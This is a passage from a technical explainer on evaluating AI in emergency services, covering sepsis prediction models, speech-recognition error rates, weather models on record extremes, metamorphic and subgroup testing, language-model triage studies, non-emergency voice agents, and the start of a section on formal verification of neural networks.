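| Threshold for 60% sensitivity (0–100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site, and its AUROC roughly matched the 0.83–0.86 that Epic reported. But the sites needed different thresholds. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have found fewer than 60% of its cases.

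The researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count, because the model can't score them reliably. At Michigan, 60% of the remaining cases is only about 42% of all sepsis cases. The model also seemed to work less well on sepsis that begins in hospital, which may explain its weaker results at the two specialist centres.

At Emory, the AUROC was 0.90 when the researchers judged each stay as a whole, but only 0.76 when they judged every 15-minute score on whether sepsis followed at any point in the stay. To find one case of sepsis within the next four hours, staff would have had to assess between 24 and 69 alerts, depending on the site.

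In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version. Other Epic models have had similar problems. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that they generally scored lower in outside tests than in the company's own, and that results varied widely between sites. By contrast, *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression* reports that Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning system first used at Duke University Hospital, performed strongly across several health systems, but adds that such results are uncommon.

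A dispatch centre considering the Copenhagen recogniser could run it on its own calls for several months, fixing the threshold in advance and hiding the alerts from dispatchers so that the alerts don't affect the comparison.

### Speech-recognition errors

Speech recognition is a likely source of trouble at a new centre. It is usually measured by the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence* (2026) reports 84 wrong, 46 missing and 27 extra words in 484 words of body-worn camera audio, a rate of 157/484, or 32.4%. The system's developers had also tried cleaning up the sound with a neural network before transcription, but this produced more errors.

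The word error rate gives every word the same weight. One wrong word in a 200-word call adds only 0.5 percentage points, even if it turns "he's not breathing" into "he's now breathing". *Real-Time Mobile Video Analytics for Pre-arrival Emergency Medical Services* (2025) compared 12 speech recognisers on 480 recordings of conversations between medics and bystanders, and found that the error rate for a whole conversation did not reliably predict the error rate for the words describing symptoms. A service should therefore count errors separately for the words its classifier depends on.

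Short answers are a particular problem for speech recognition. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a review of clinical uses, reports that systems from Google and Amazon got sounds such as "mm-hm" and "uh-uh" wrong more than 90% of the time. A caller may say only "uh-uh" when a dispatcher asks whether the patient is breathing.

In some tests, language affects accuracy much more than background noise does. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) compared dictation systems in quiet English, in English with a fan running and in other languages. One version of OpenAI's Whisper got 3.2% of words wrong in quiet English, 4.2% with the fan on and 12.1% in other languages. Google's Gemini got 2.1%, 1.6% and 7.8% wrong. A fan is much easier to cope with than a siren or a bad mobile connection.

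Speech recognition can be far less accurate on telephone calls. In an older comparison, *Using automated syllable counting to detect missing information in speech transcripts*, human transcripts of telephone recordings averaged 337 words and machine transcripts 180. The average word error rate was 63%, against 24% for better recordings made with an app. To isolate the effect of the line, *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (2025) counted the characters that people and speech recognisers got wrong when transcribing licence plates over voice links with different amounts of damage. A dispatch centre could run the same test with addresses.

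Distress can increase the errors that speech recognisers make on accented speech. *TRIDENT* (2025), a design for emergency calls in the Caribbean, explains that speakers under acute stress tend to shift towards more creole-heavy speech, which recognisers handle worst. A test on calm speakers from the same region would therefore underestimate the error rate on emergency calls. The clinical review also found higher error rates for Black speakers.

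Speech recognisers can also produce words that nobody said. *Beyond Word Error Rate* found that 8.1% of the words one ElevenLabs system produced from quiet English recordings were extra. But it compared the transcripts with the script that speakers were meant to read, so speakers may have said some of the extra words. The clinical review reports that commercial systems invented filler words. None of these error rates comes from live emergency calls, and none separates invented phrases from other extra words. A centre can check for invented words by finding stretches of its recordings in which nobody speaks, since any words in the transcript there are invented.

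### Weather beyond the record

Call recognisers are hard to test on emergencies unlike any in their training data, because such emergencies are rare. Weather models are easier to test on unfamiliar conditions, because scientists have decades of global measurements and can identify exactly when conditions went outside the range of earlier measurements.

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested three neural models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, on record-breaking weather. They divided the world into grid cells and found the highest and lowest temperatures and strongest winds in each cell for each month from 1979 to 2017. They then collected every case in 2018 and 2020 that broke one of these records. There were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020 alone, though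 one heatwave can set records in many neighbouring cells.

The neural models mostly had smaller errors than the European Centre's high-resolution physics model across all weather, but the physics model did better on record-breaking weather at almost every forecast range. The neural models underestimated record heat, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

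Other researchers dispute that conclusion because the neural models in the test produce a single value, and training them to minimise squared error makes that value an average. Suppose tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 38°C or 42°C, and the record is 41°C. The best forecast under squared error is 40°C. If the temperature reaches 42°C, that forecast is two degrees too low and fails to predict the record, even though it was based on the correct odds. A forecast of a 50% chance of breaking the record would be much more useful.

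In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes. In 2022, 39–45% of heat records on land were hotter than every member of the European Centre's physics ensemble. For the neural model WeatherNext 2, the share was 9–17%. A simple statistical correction lowered the physics ensemble's share to 9–16%, but the neural model still gave more accurate probabilities overall.

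These results depend heavily on what counts as the true temperature. Wessel and colleagues had two standard reconstructions of the weather in 2022. One contained about 623,000 heat records and the other about 796,000, but only about 317,000 appeared in both. When checked against weather station measurements, the neural ensembles still missed fewer records than the physics ensemble, but they missed 50–52% of the records.

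Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) tested four neural ensembles in *Beyond the record* and also found that they beat the physics ensemble on heat and cold records, with mixed results for wind. But in forecasts two days ahead, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement on heat records came from occasions when no record fell. It raised fewer false alarms but was hardly any better when a record did fall. For cold well beyond the previous record, however, all four neural models were better on the records themselves. The comparable result for heat is based on only 28 cases.

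Both ensemble studies are preprints that cover a single year. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 73 comparisons and concludes that the peer-reviewed evidence still favours physics models for record-breaking events. Only a handful of the 73 examined such events, and nearly all of those used single-value forecasts.

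A model may be able to forecast a record-breaking local event if its training data includes similar events elsewhere. Messori and colleagues report that two neural models forecast the 2024 rain in Dubai up to eight days ahead, although the rainfall was about twice the regional maximum in their training data. They think the models had learned from similar storms in other regions. In a stricter test, researchers removed all strong tropical cyclones from a model's training data, and the model then struggled to predict the most powerful ones.

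A warning service needs separate results for record events, including both misses and false alarms, because a neural model with a good average score may still fail on unprecedented events. This evidence doesn't show that neural models always fail on them. The choice of model also depends on how much protection costs relative to the losses it prevents. In one comparison in the review, the physics model was more valuable where protection was relatively cheap, because it caught more extremes, and a neural model was more valuable where protection was expensive.

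### Metamorphic testing

Engineers can also search for errors with metamorphic testing. They change an existing input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, then check whether it does. They don't need to know the correct answer for the original input. *Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software* (2025) calls the expected connection between the two outputs a metamorphic relation.

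In an invented transcript, a caller says, "My husband's collapsed in the kitchen. He's not answering me and he isn't breathing. We're at 14 Mill Road." The recogniser gives the transcript a probability of 0.81, above the alert threshold of 0.50. An engineer changes one thing at a time and reruns the recogniser after each change.

| Change to the transcript | Expected effect | New probability | Result |
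|---|---|---|---|
| "14 Mill Road" becomes "9 Church Lane" | Same decision | 0.80 | Pass |
| "My husband's" becomes "My neighbour's" | Same decision | 0.77 | Pass |
| The caller adds "Sorry, the dog's barking" | Same decision | 0.43 | Fail: alert lost |
| "He's not answering me and he isn't breathing" becomes "He's sitting up and talking to me" | Lower probability | 0.12 | Pass |

A barking dog doesn't affect whether the man is in cardiac arrest, so one of the two decisions must be wrong. An engineer could tell this without knowing what happened to him. The last change is included because a recogniser that never raised an alert would pass every test that only required the decision to stay the same.

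The engineer then applies each of the three harmless changes to many calls. With 500 transcripts, this gives 1,500 pairs to compare. Suppose the decision differs in 60 pairs. People read all 60 and reject 15 because the edit altered the meaning. The remaining 45 are failures, which is a failure rate of 3% for these edits. The effect on real calls depends on how often callers say such things.

The human check is essential when a program writes the changes. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) describes two ways of choosing them. One inserts words from earlier misclassified examples. The other removes or weakens the word that most influenced the decision. The second is riskier on an emergency call because if that word is "breathing", removing it may remove the evidence, and the recogniser would be right to change its decision.

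Engineers can apply the same idea to a whole conversation or to sound. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a method that changes the dialogue, sometimes keeping the context and sometimes deliberately altering it. In an emergency call, for example, the test might move the caller's address before the symptoms. With audio, the engineer can add traffic noise or lower the volume, but the result must still sound realistic. *Generative Testing of Automated Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) points out that a different transcript isn't necessarily a fault. "OK" and "okay" mean the same thing, so it is better to check whether the alert changes.

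### Automatic subgroup discovery

Metamorphic testing finds only the weaknesses that someone thought to test for. Subgroup discovery, also called slice discovery, starts from the network's errors on real cases and looks for what they have in common. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) describes these methods as dividing the data into coherent groups with high error rates, without anyone having to name the groups in advance.

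The engineer starts with calls that have known outcomes and weren't used in training. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) explains that a deep network usually fits its training data almost perfectly, which leaves too few errors to group. Another network turns each call into a list of numbers, so that similar calls have similar numbers. A clustering program then groups calls that are close together and have similar errors, and the engineer looks for groups whose error rate exceeds the average by a set margin. Someone then listens to the calls in each of these groups and suggests what they share.

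Suppose a service does this with the 1,110 arrests from the Copenhagen trial, of which the recogniser missed 166, or 15%. The program finds a group of 30 arrests with 18 misses, a miss rate of 60%, and a listener hears running water in all of them. The engineer suspects that water caused the misses, searches the rest of the recordings for it, and finds it in another 90 arrests, of which the recogniser missed only four. The miss rate for all 120 is about 18%, too close to 15% to show that water makes any difference.

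The program exaggerated the problem because it had used the errors to form the group. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) describes this as a known weakness and explains that a network that does badly on the discovered group often doesn't do badly on everything that fits the group's description. The engineer should treat the description as a hypothesis and test it on new calls that include enough arrests to give a narrow confidence interval.

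Researchers usually evaluate these methods by checking whether they can recover groups already known to cause errors. *CB-SLICE* (2026) takes the ten cases that a method ranks as most typical of a discovered group and counts how many belong to the known one. A score of ten out of ten means the group is easy to recognise, but the method may still have missed most of the known group.

The search also depends on how the engineer represents the calls as numbers. If the numbers come only from the transcripts, the program can't group callers by accent unless the accent leaves a pattern in the transcribed words. To find a problem with accents, the engineer should include numbers that describe the sound of the calls.

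### Neuron coverage

Software engineers often measure how much of a program their tests have run. If Intrado's routing program had a separate branch for a full counter, a coverage tool could have shown that no test had reached it. Neuron coverage applies this idea to neural networks by counting the units, or neurons, that a test set activates. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to DeepXplore, a testing system introduced in 2017, and notes that researchers have since proposed many variations.

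To measure coverage, an engineer chooses an activation level, runs every test case and records each unit whose output exceeds that level at least once. Coverage is the fraction of units recorded. If it is low, the engineer adds or alters inputs to activate the remaining units.

Activating every unit in a test doesn't show that the network combines their outputs correctly, as the two-unit network from the first section illustrates. Suppose a caller reports that the patient isn't breathing but is talking, so both inputs are 1. The units produce 0.5 and 1, so with an activation level of zero, this one call achieves 100% coverage. If the patient really is talking, the network is right not to raise an alert, and the test passes. Yet the same network missed the arrest of the man who "was talking a minute ago", which had the same inputs.

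Studies of larger networks have also found coverage to be a poor guide. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) examined seven coverage criteria on six combinations of network and dataset, with test sets of five sizes. Across these 210 configurations, coverage was not a good indicator of how many faults a test set would find. *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing* (2023) found that coverage was also ineffective for deciding which tests to run first.

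Coverage may still help engineers generate unusual inputs. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) repeated an earlier comparison and found that coverage-driven searches uncovered fewer defects than gradient-based attacks, which use the slope of the network's error to choose harmful changes. But retraining on the examples from those attacks didn't repair the defects that the coverage-driven searches had found. The earlier study attributed this to the two methods altering inputs differently, but retraining still didn't repair the defects when Yang and colleagues restricted the coverage-driven searches to the kind of change that gradient-based attacks use. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (Yuan, Pang and Wang, 2021) proposed measuring the pattern of outputs across a whole layer instead of counting single units, but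 a later review criticized that criterion too. Until a criterion reliably predicts faults, a service shouldn't accept a high coverage figure as evidence that a network is safe.

### When a search finds nothing

Testing can reveal errors in a network, but it can't prove that there are none unless it covers every possible input. Suppose a transcript has 20 places where the caller could have used any of five equivalent wordings. The call then has $5^{20}$ possible versions, or about 95 trillion, and checking them all at a thousand tests a second would take about 3,000 years. If the recogniser missed the arrest in one version in a billion, about 95,000 versions would be faulty, yet a billion random tests would still have a 37% chance of finding none of them.

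A service can't use the passes from a search in the formulas for sample size, because an engineer or a program chose the cases instead of drawing them at random from real calls. The search also can't reveal errors on wordings it doesn't include.

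## Testing systems built on language models

A language model is a large neural network trained to continue text. Emergency services use language models to talk to callers, summarise calls and suggest how urgent a case is. The testing methods described so far apply to these systems too, but someone first has to decide which answers are acceptable. Test results may no longer hold when the supplier changes the model.

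### Why they are harder to test than a classifier

A language model's answer needs interpretation before anyone can score it, unlike the output of the cardiac-arrest recogniser, which either raises an alert or doesn't. For example, a caller with diabetes might describe thirst and nausea, and the system might reply, "Check your blood sugar now, and go to the emergency department if it's high." If the reference answer is "go to the emergency department now", one scorer could count this reply as a dangerous miss and another as sound advice.

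The same input can also produce different answers. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely word. At zero it should always pick the most likely word, but its answers can still vary. Wong and Wong (2026), in *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, ran a model at temperature zero on 236 triage notes from a Hong Kong hospital, and its accuracy still had a standard deviation of nearly one percentage point.

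Small changes to a request can greatly change a model's answer. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave five models the same asthma case 25 times in each of two formats. When the models had to answer with a letter from A to D, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care in 4 of the 25 runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. Both recommended it every time when they could answer in their own words. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats.

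Voice agents are also harder to test on recorded calls. Copenhagen's recogniser does not speak, so researchers could test it on recordings from 2014. A voice agent asks its own questions, but a recording contains only the caller's answers to the human dispatcher. Once the agent asks something different, the rest of the recording is of little use.

Finally, the supplier may change the system. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health service from 9 to 11 January 2026. Users can't choose which version of the model answers them, so the results describe the service only on those three days. A call centre with a similar product can't simply combine test results from before and after an update, because the sample-size formulas assume a constant miss rate.

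### A test procedure

Suppose a centre wants to test a voice agent for its non-emergency line. The agent may answer routine questions but must pass every emergency to a dispatcher. The centre first fixes and records everything that affects the answers, including the model's version, instructions and temperature setting, the documents it can look up, the speech recogniser and the rules for transferring a call. If any of these changes, the centre needs to test the system again.

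Clinicians and dispatchers then write scripts, each with an opening line, a set of facts and a rule for when the caller reveals them. For example, a caller says, "My dad's had a fall, and I wondered if someone could help him up." She mentions his slurred speech and weak arm, which suggest a stroke, only if the agent asks how he is. An agent that takes the address and promises a call back has missed the possible stroke. The centre also needs a version in which the father is unhurt, because otherwise an agent that transferred every caller would get full marks. Fraile Navarro and colleagues describe conversations with scripted answers as the most important missing experiment in this field.

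The centre runs each script several times, starting a new conversation each time. If the agent mishandles a script in 10% of runs, a single run has a 90% chance of missing the fault, and the centre needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. But repeats can't replace new scripts, because runs of the same script aren't independent cases.

A language model can also play the caller, which produces far more variety than scripts. *DispatchMAS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used one model as the caller and another as the dispatcher in 100 invented emergency calls. The callers included patients, bystanders, relatives and people with limited English. Four physicians judged that the simulated dispatcher contacted the right services in 94% of the calls and gave advice in 91%. An automated analysis classed 90.4% of the dialogue as emotionally neutral. Li and colleagues present this as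 a strength, which it may be in a dispatcher, but such calm callers make the test easy. Simulated callers are therefore better for finding faults than for estimating how often real calls will go wrong.

Clinicians then score the calls without knowing which system or version handled them. They count under-triage errors (treating a case as less urgent than it is) separately from over-triage errors (treating it as more urgent than it is).

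Centres with thousands of test calls may want a second language model to score the results, but they then need to check that model too. Suppose the agent under-triages 20 of 1,000 emergency test calls. The judging model spots 18 of them but also wrongly flags 3% of the other 980, or about 29 calls. It therefore flags about 47 calls, more than twice the true number of errors. Clinicians can remove the false flags by reading all the flagged calls, but they also have to read some of the calls the model didn't flag to find out whether it misses errors.

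Fraile Navarro and colleagues used two models to judge free-text answers, and the judges disagreed on 11.5% of one set. A physician then labelled 24 answers, chosen to include many hard ones, without seeing the judges' labels. When the physician took a second look at 15 disputed answers, they agreed with at least one judge every time about what the answer had recommended, but their own view of the right advice matched the reference in only 6. The judges had mostly read the answers correctly, and the larger disagreement was about whether the reference was right.

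### Weighted kappa and the Thessaloniki study

Studies of triage often report weighted kappa, a measure of agreement between two sets of urgency levels that allows for chance. In the quadratic version, which Lansiaux, Azzouz and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments*, set out, an error of two levels counts four times as much as an error of one. If $D_o$ is the average squared difference between the two sets of levels, and $D_e$ is what that average would be if the same levels were paired at random, then

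$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose physicians rate 25 patients as urgent, 50 as intermediate and 25 as minor. A model that rates everyone as intermediate agrees with them half the time, but $D_o$ and $D_e$ are both 0.5, so its kappa is 0. A second model rates 10 of the intermediate patients as urgent and 10 of the minor ones as intermediate, and agrees with the physicians on the rest. Its $D_o$ is 0.2 and its $D_e$ is 1, so its kappa is 0.8. A third model makes the opposite errors, rating 10 urgent patients as intermediate and 10 intermediate ones as minor. Its kappa is also 0.8, although it leaves 10 of the 25 urgent patients waiting. Kappa therefore can't replace separate counts of under-triage and over-triage.

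Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, compared seven language models from 2025 with physicians at a university hospital in Thessaloniki. They gave each model the notes from 39,375 emergency visits and asked it to rate each visit's urgency on a five-level scale. They measured agreement with the physicians using weighted kappa. DeepSeek scored highest at 0.467, followed by Gemini 2.5 at 0.465, and the faster version of GPT-5 scored lowest at 0.176. Overall, the models tended to over-triage.

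The paper reports two different kappas for Claude Sonnet 4. The abstract gives about 0.467, the same as DeepSeek, while the results section gives 0.402. The lower figure fits better with a further analysis in the paper, in which DeepSeek agreed with the physicians significantly more than Claude did on the same patients.

The researchers also left out invalid answers, such as those naming a clinic that doesn't exist, although in use such answers leave staff without the help they expected. DeepSeek, the top scorer, had the most cases removed, at 9.6%. The abstract gives an accuracy of 61.7% for the best models. If that is DeepSeek's accuracy on its valid answers, counting the invalid ones as wrong would lower it to about 56%.

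A more basic limitation is that the study measured agreement with the physicians and didn't track what happened to the patients. If a physician underrated the urgency of a patient's condition and the patient later collapsed, a model that rated the patient as urgent would have been marked wrong. The physicians could also see the patients, while the models had only the written record.

Wong and Wong also checked outcomes. Of 130 patients who turned out to be seriously ill, the nurses had identified 117 at first triage. A language model that could look up the hospital's guidelines and similar past cases identified 124.

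Without those extra materials, the same model had a kappa of 0.801 but matched the reference level in only 54.2% of cases. This kappa is much higher than the one in Thessaloniki, although the accuracy is lower. The Hong Kong sample was designed to include extra patients from the rarer levels, which may partly explain the difference. A wider spread of urgency raises $D_e$, and so raises kappa for errors of the same size. Kappas from different hospitals are therefore a poor basis for choosing between models.

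### Newer models and simulated dialogues

Two studies published in October 2026 report much better results, though on easier or more artificial tasks. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models on 50 written cases, three times each, with urologists scoring the answers. The models chose the correct triage level out of three 89% of the time. Half the cases were emergencies, so a program that sent every patient to the emergency department would have scored 50% without missing an emergency.

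Four of the six models recommended emergency care in every run of all 25 emergencies. By the earlier formula, this only rules out a miss rate above about 11%. Claude Opus 4.8 missed an emergency in 5 of its 75 answers (6.7%), but those misses involved three of the 25 cases (12%). In at least two of those three cases, it recommended emergency care in some runs but not others.

The urologists also judged 28 of the 900 answers to contain a dangerous error. Only six answers in the whole study failed to send an emergency patient to hospital, so at least 22 of the 28 contained a dangerous error of another kind. Some included unsafe instructions for self-treatment, which a test that compared only urgency levels would have missed.

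The other study is larger, with 1,000 cases, but its conversations are artificial. In *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Emergency Triage Using Synthetic Clinical Dialogues*, Albalawi, Alotaibi and colleagues (2026) took patient records from a US hospital database and had GPT-4.1 turn each into a short conversation between a nurse and a pilgrim at the Hajj. GPT-5.2 then assigned each case a triage level. It was right in 41.8% of cases when given only the record and in 71.1% when also given the conversation. Under-triage among the most urgent patients fell from 68.5% to 5.5%.

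The improvement may have come from hints about the correct triage level in the conversations. The researchers had given GPT-4.1 that level and told it how patients at each level behave. The most urgent were to be barely responsive, for instance, and the least urgent were to want reassurance. The researchers checked 50 conversations and found no clinical information that wasn't already in the records, but GPT-5.2 may still have inferred the level from the way GPT-4.1 wrote the patient. One way to test this would be to have GPT-4.1 write a second conversation from the same record with a false level. If GPT-5.2's answer followed the false level, it was inferring the level from the conversation.

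Researchers rely on artificial conversations because real ones are scarce. Lansiaux and colleagues had usable recordings for only 657 of 73,236 visits to a hospital in Lille, and four of those patients were in the most urgent class. A model that classified all four correctly could still miss half of the patients in that class in wider use.

### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

Ramaswamy and colleagues gave ChatGPT Health 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and whether something in the message played down the symptoms. The most widely reported result was that it under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies. This figure comes from 64 answers to only four cases, two of asthma attacks and two of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. In 33 answers, 28 of them about asthma, it advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours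 rather than going to the emergency department. In an added test with strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and torn aortas, it recommended the emergency department in all 128 answers.

ChatGPT Health recommended more urgent care than needed in 64.8% of its answers for patients who could safely have stayed at home. In one case, in which a person with suicidal thoughts had identified a method, it displayed its crisis message in all 16 versions without laboratory results and in none of the 16 that included them.

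The journal's reviewers objected that the prompts were unlike what patients write and forced the model to answer by picking a letter. One added that the 16 versions mostly made little difference to the answers, so the system hadn't really faced 960 separate tests. An OpenAI spokesperson similarly told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios".

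Fraile Navarro and colleagues then tested how much the format mattered, using the same cases on six other models. For the four emergency cases, under-triage varied widely:

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 16.7% |
| Original, without the answer instructions | Free text | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50.0% |
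| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Letter | 20.8% |

In every free-text "miss" on the rewritten cases, the judges scored the advice as seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours. Many of these answers included advice to be seen the same day, or to go to the emergency department if a home test result was high. The physician who audited the scoring also doubted that the asthma patient needed to go to the emergency department immediately.

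This makes 51.6% a poor estimate of how often language models miss emergencies. The reply didn't test ChatGPT Health, so it doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe. It also can't separate a change in the advice from a change in how the judges scored it, because the models produced new answers in each format. A service should test the format it will use and publish the answers along with the scores.

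### Voice agents on non-emergency lines

Voice agents already handle far more calls than any of these studies tested. Snohomish County in Washington State has processed more than 200,000 non-emergency calls through an agent called Ava since late 2024, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Snohomish County 911 among the first in the nation to use AI*. Lake County, Indiana, processed more than 35,000 in six months with the same product, and a staff member checks its work, according to CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls*.

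Some people with an emergency ring the non-emergency number, so these agents need a way to transfer those calls. In Norfolk, Virginia, calls that need police or firefighters go to a live operator, according to WVTF's *Calling Norfolk police for something that's not an emergency?* (2026). Arlington County's system compares the caller's words with a list for each type of enquiry and asks the caller to confirm the match. If the caller says no, it transfers the call to a person, as *Use of AI for Non Emergency Call Diversion in PSAPs* explains.

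The published results mostly measure workload. Norfolk's agent handles over 40% of non-emergency calls, according to WTKR's *Norfolk uses artificial intelligence to handle thousands of non-emergency calls*, but the city gave no data showing faster emergency response. *Calif. sheriff's department to answer non-emergency calls with AI* (Figueroa, 2026) reports that San Diego County's agent diverted almost 20% of calls after a week. The supplier, Motorola Solutions, claims a "deflection rate" of 71% there, which may cover a later period or define diversion differently. A deflection rate also doesn't measure whether the agent transferred the callers who needed a person.

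None of these published accounts gives the number of emergencies that an agent failed to pass on, though the centres and suppliers may have counted them. Tests before launch may not measure this either. Fairfax County (2025) limited an early test to calls that needed no police, fire or medical response. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant the test couldn't show whether the system recognises an emergency.

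Checking a random sample of calls is unlikely to find these failures. Suppose 35 of Lake County's 35,000 calls were emergencies, and the agent transferred 32 and missed three. A reviewer who listened to 1,000 of the calls that the agent closed would have about an 8% chance of finding any of the three. A more efficient method would be to look for closed calls that were followed within hours by a 911 call from the same number or address, though this would miss callers who never rang back.

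### From good vignette scores to safe live calls

A good score on written vignettes shows that a model can often judge urgency when someone has already collected and organised the facts. In a live call, the agent also has to obtain those facts. Suppose the agent gets the crucial symptom from 90% of callers with an emergency, the speech recogniser transcribes the symptom correctly in 95% of those calls, the model then judges the urgency correctly in 98%, and 99% of the transfers succeed. About 83% of emergencies would then reach a dispatcher. A perfect vignette score would raise that to just 85%, so most of the failures come from steps that the vignettes don't test.

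Researchers disagree about whether vignette tests understate or overstate the errors a system would make with real patients. Ramaswamy and colleagues argued in their reply to reviewers that real patients give less complete information, so the error rates in their test are probably a lower bound. Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that a system in conversation can ask for missing information, and that 60% of the free-text answers in their main test made the advice depend on something the patient had yet to check or report. Both effects are plausible, and neither study measured a full conversation, so vignette scores are not enough to determine how safe an agent will be on live calls.

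A centre could get direct evidence by having a dispatcher listen to every call the agent takes, ready to step in, and counting the emergencies it would have missed. Ruling out a miss rate of 1% requires 299 emergencies, even if the agent misses none. If one call in 1,000 is an emergency, the centre would need about 299,000 calls, which would take more than four years at Lake County's rate. The supplier would probably update the model in that time. Staff could get results sooner by ringing the line with scripted emergencies, but they would be acting, and a real caller might never mention the symptom that matters.

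## Proving properties of a network by formal verification

The small network in the first section had just two hidden units, so a few lines were enough to prove that it never raises an alert when the caller has definitely mentioned the patient talking. For networks with hundreds or millions of hidden units, engineers use a verifier.

### What a verifier has to show

A specification consists of a set $X$ of inputs and a set $S$ of safe outputs. If $f$ is the network, the verifier has to show that

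$$f(x) \in S \quad \text{for every } x \in X$$

or else return a counterexample, an input in $X$ whose output lies outside $S$. In the first section's example, $X$ contained every input with $x_2 = 1$ and $x_1$ between 0 and 1, and $S$ contained every probability below the alert threshold.

Much of the research concerns local robustness, the property that the network's decision stays the same for every input within a stated distance of a given one. If $x$ is the given input and $\varepsilon$ the distance, the specification is

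$$\text{decision}(x') = \text{decision}(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon$$

The condition on the right allows every number in the input to change at once, each by up to $\varepsilon$. A second of telephone sound typically consists of 8,000 numbers, so a proof of local robustness for that second would show that no combination of 8,000 changes within this limit could turn an alert off.

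A specification can also compare two inputs. For the first section's network, it seems reasonable to require that the score never falls when the caller sounds more certain that the patient isn't breathing and nothing else changes. Raising $x_1$ never lowers $h_1$ and never raises $h_2$. The score adds a multiple of $h_1$ and subtracts a multiple of $h_2$, so it never falls, and the network meets the requirement.

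The methods in this section are easiest to follow on an even simpler network. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between −1 and 1, and one output:

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

A ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Here $y$ represents a risk score, and an alarm goes off when it exceeds 2.5. We want to prove that $y \le 2.5$ for all permitted inputs, which would mean the alarm never goes off.

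### Looking for a counterexample with gradients

Many verifiers first try to disprove the claim, because a single counterexample is enough to do so. Trying inputs at random is inefficient, so they use a gradient-based attack. The attack keeps the network's weights fixed, unlike training, and calculates how the output changes with each input value. It then adjusts those values to bring the output closer to a forbidden one. If a step takes the input outside the permitted set, the program moves it back to the nearest permitted point. This version of the attack is called projected gradient descent.

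The attack on the example starts at $x_1 = 0.2$ and $x_2 = 0.1$, where $y = 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4$. Both ReLUs have positive inputs, so $y$ rises by 2 for each unit of $x_1$ and doesn't depend on $x_2$. With a step size of 0.25, $x_1$ goes to 0.7 and $y$ to 1.4. The next step would take $x_1$ to 1.2, but the program brings it back to 1, where $y = 2$. Further steps change nothing. If the claim had been that $y \le 1.5$, this point would be a counterexample.

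The attack failed to disprove $y \le 2.5$, but that doesn't prove the claim, because the attack might have missed an input where $y$ is larger. If it had started from $x_1 = -0.5$ and $x_2 = 0.2$, it wouldn't even have found an input where $y$ reaches 2. Both ReLUs have negative inputs there, so small changes to $x_1$ and $x_2$ leave $y$ at zero and give the attack no direction to follow. A quarter of all possible starting points have this problem, so engineers repeat an attack from many different starting points.

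*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between verifiers, in which the success of these attacks varied widely. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, finds counterexamples only by projected gradient descent. It found 38 of the 47 known counterexamples in a set of problems about aircraft networks. In another set, the designers had planted counterexamples that such attacks have trouble finding. SuperSimple found none of these, while the contest's winner, α,β-CROWN, found 45.

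### Bounding the output

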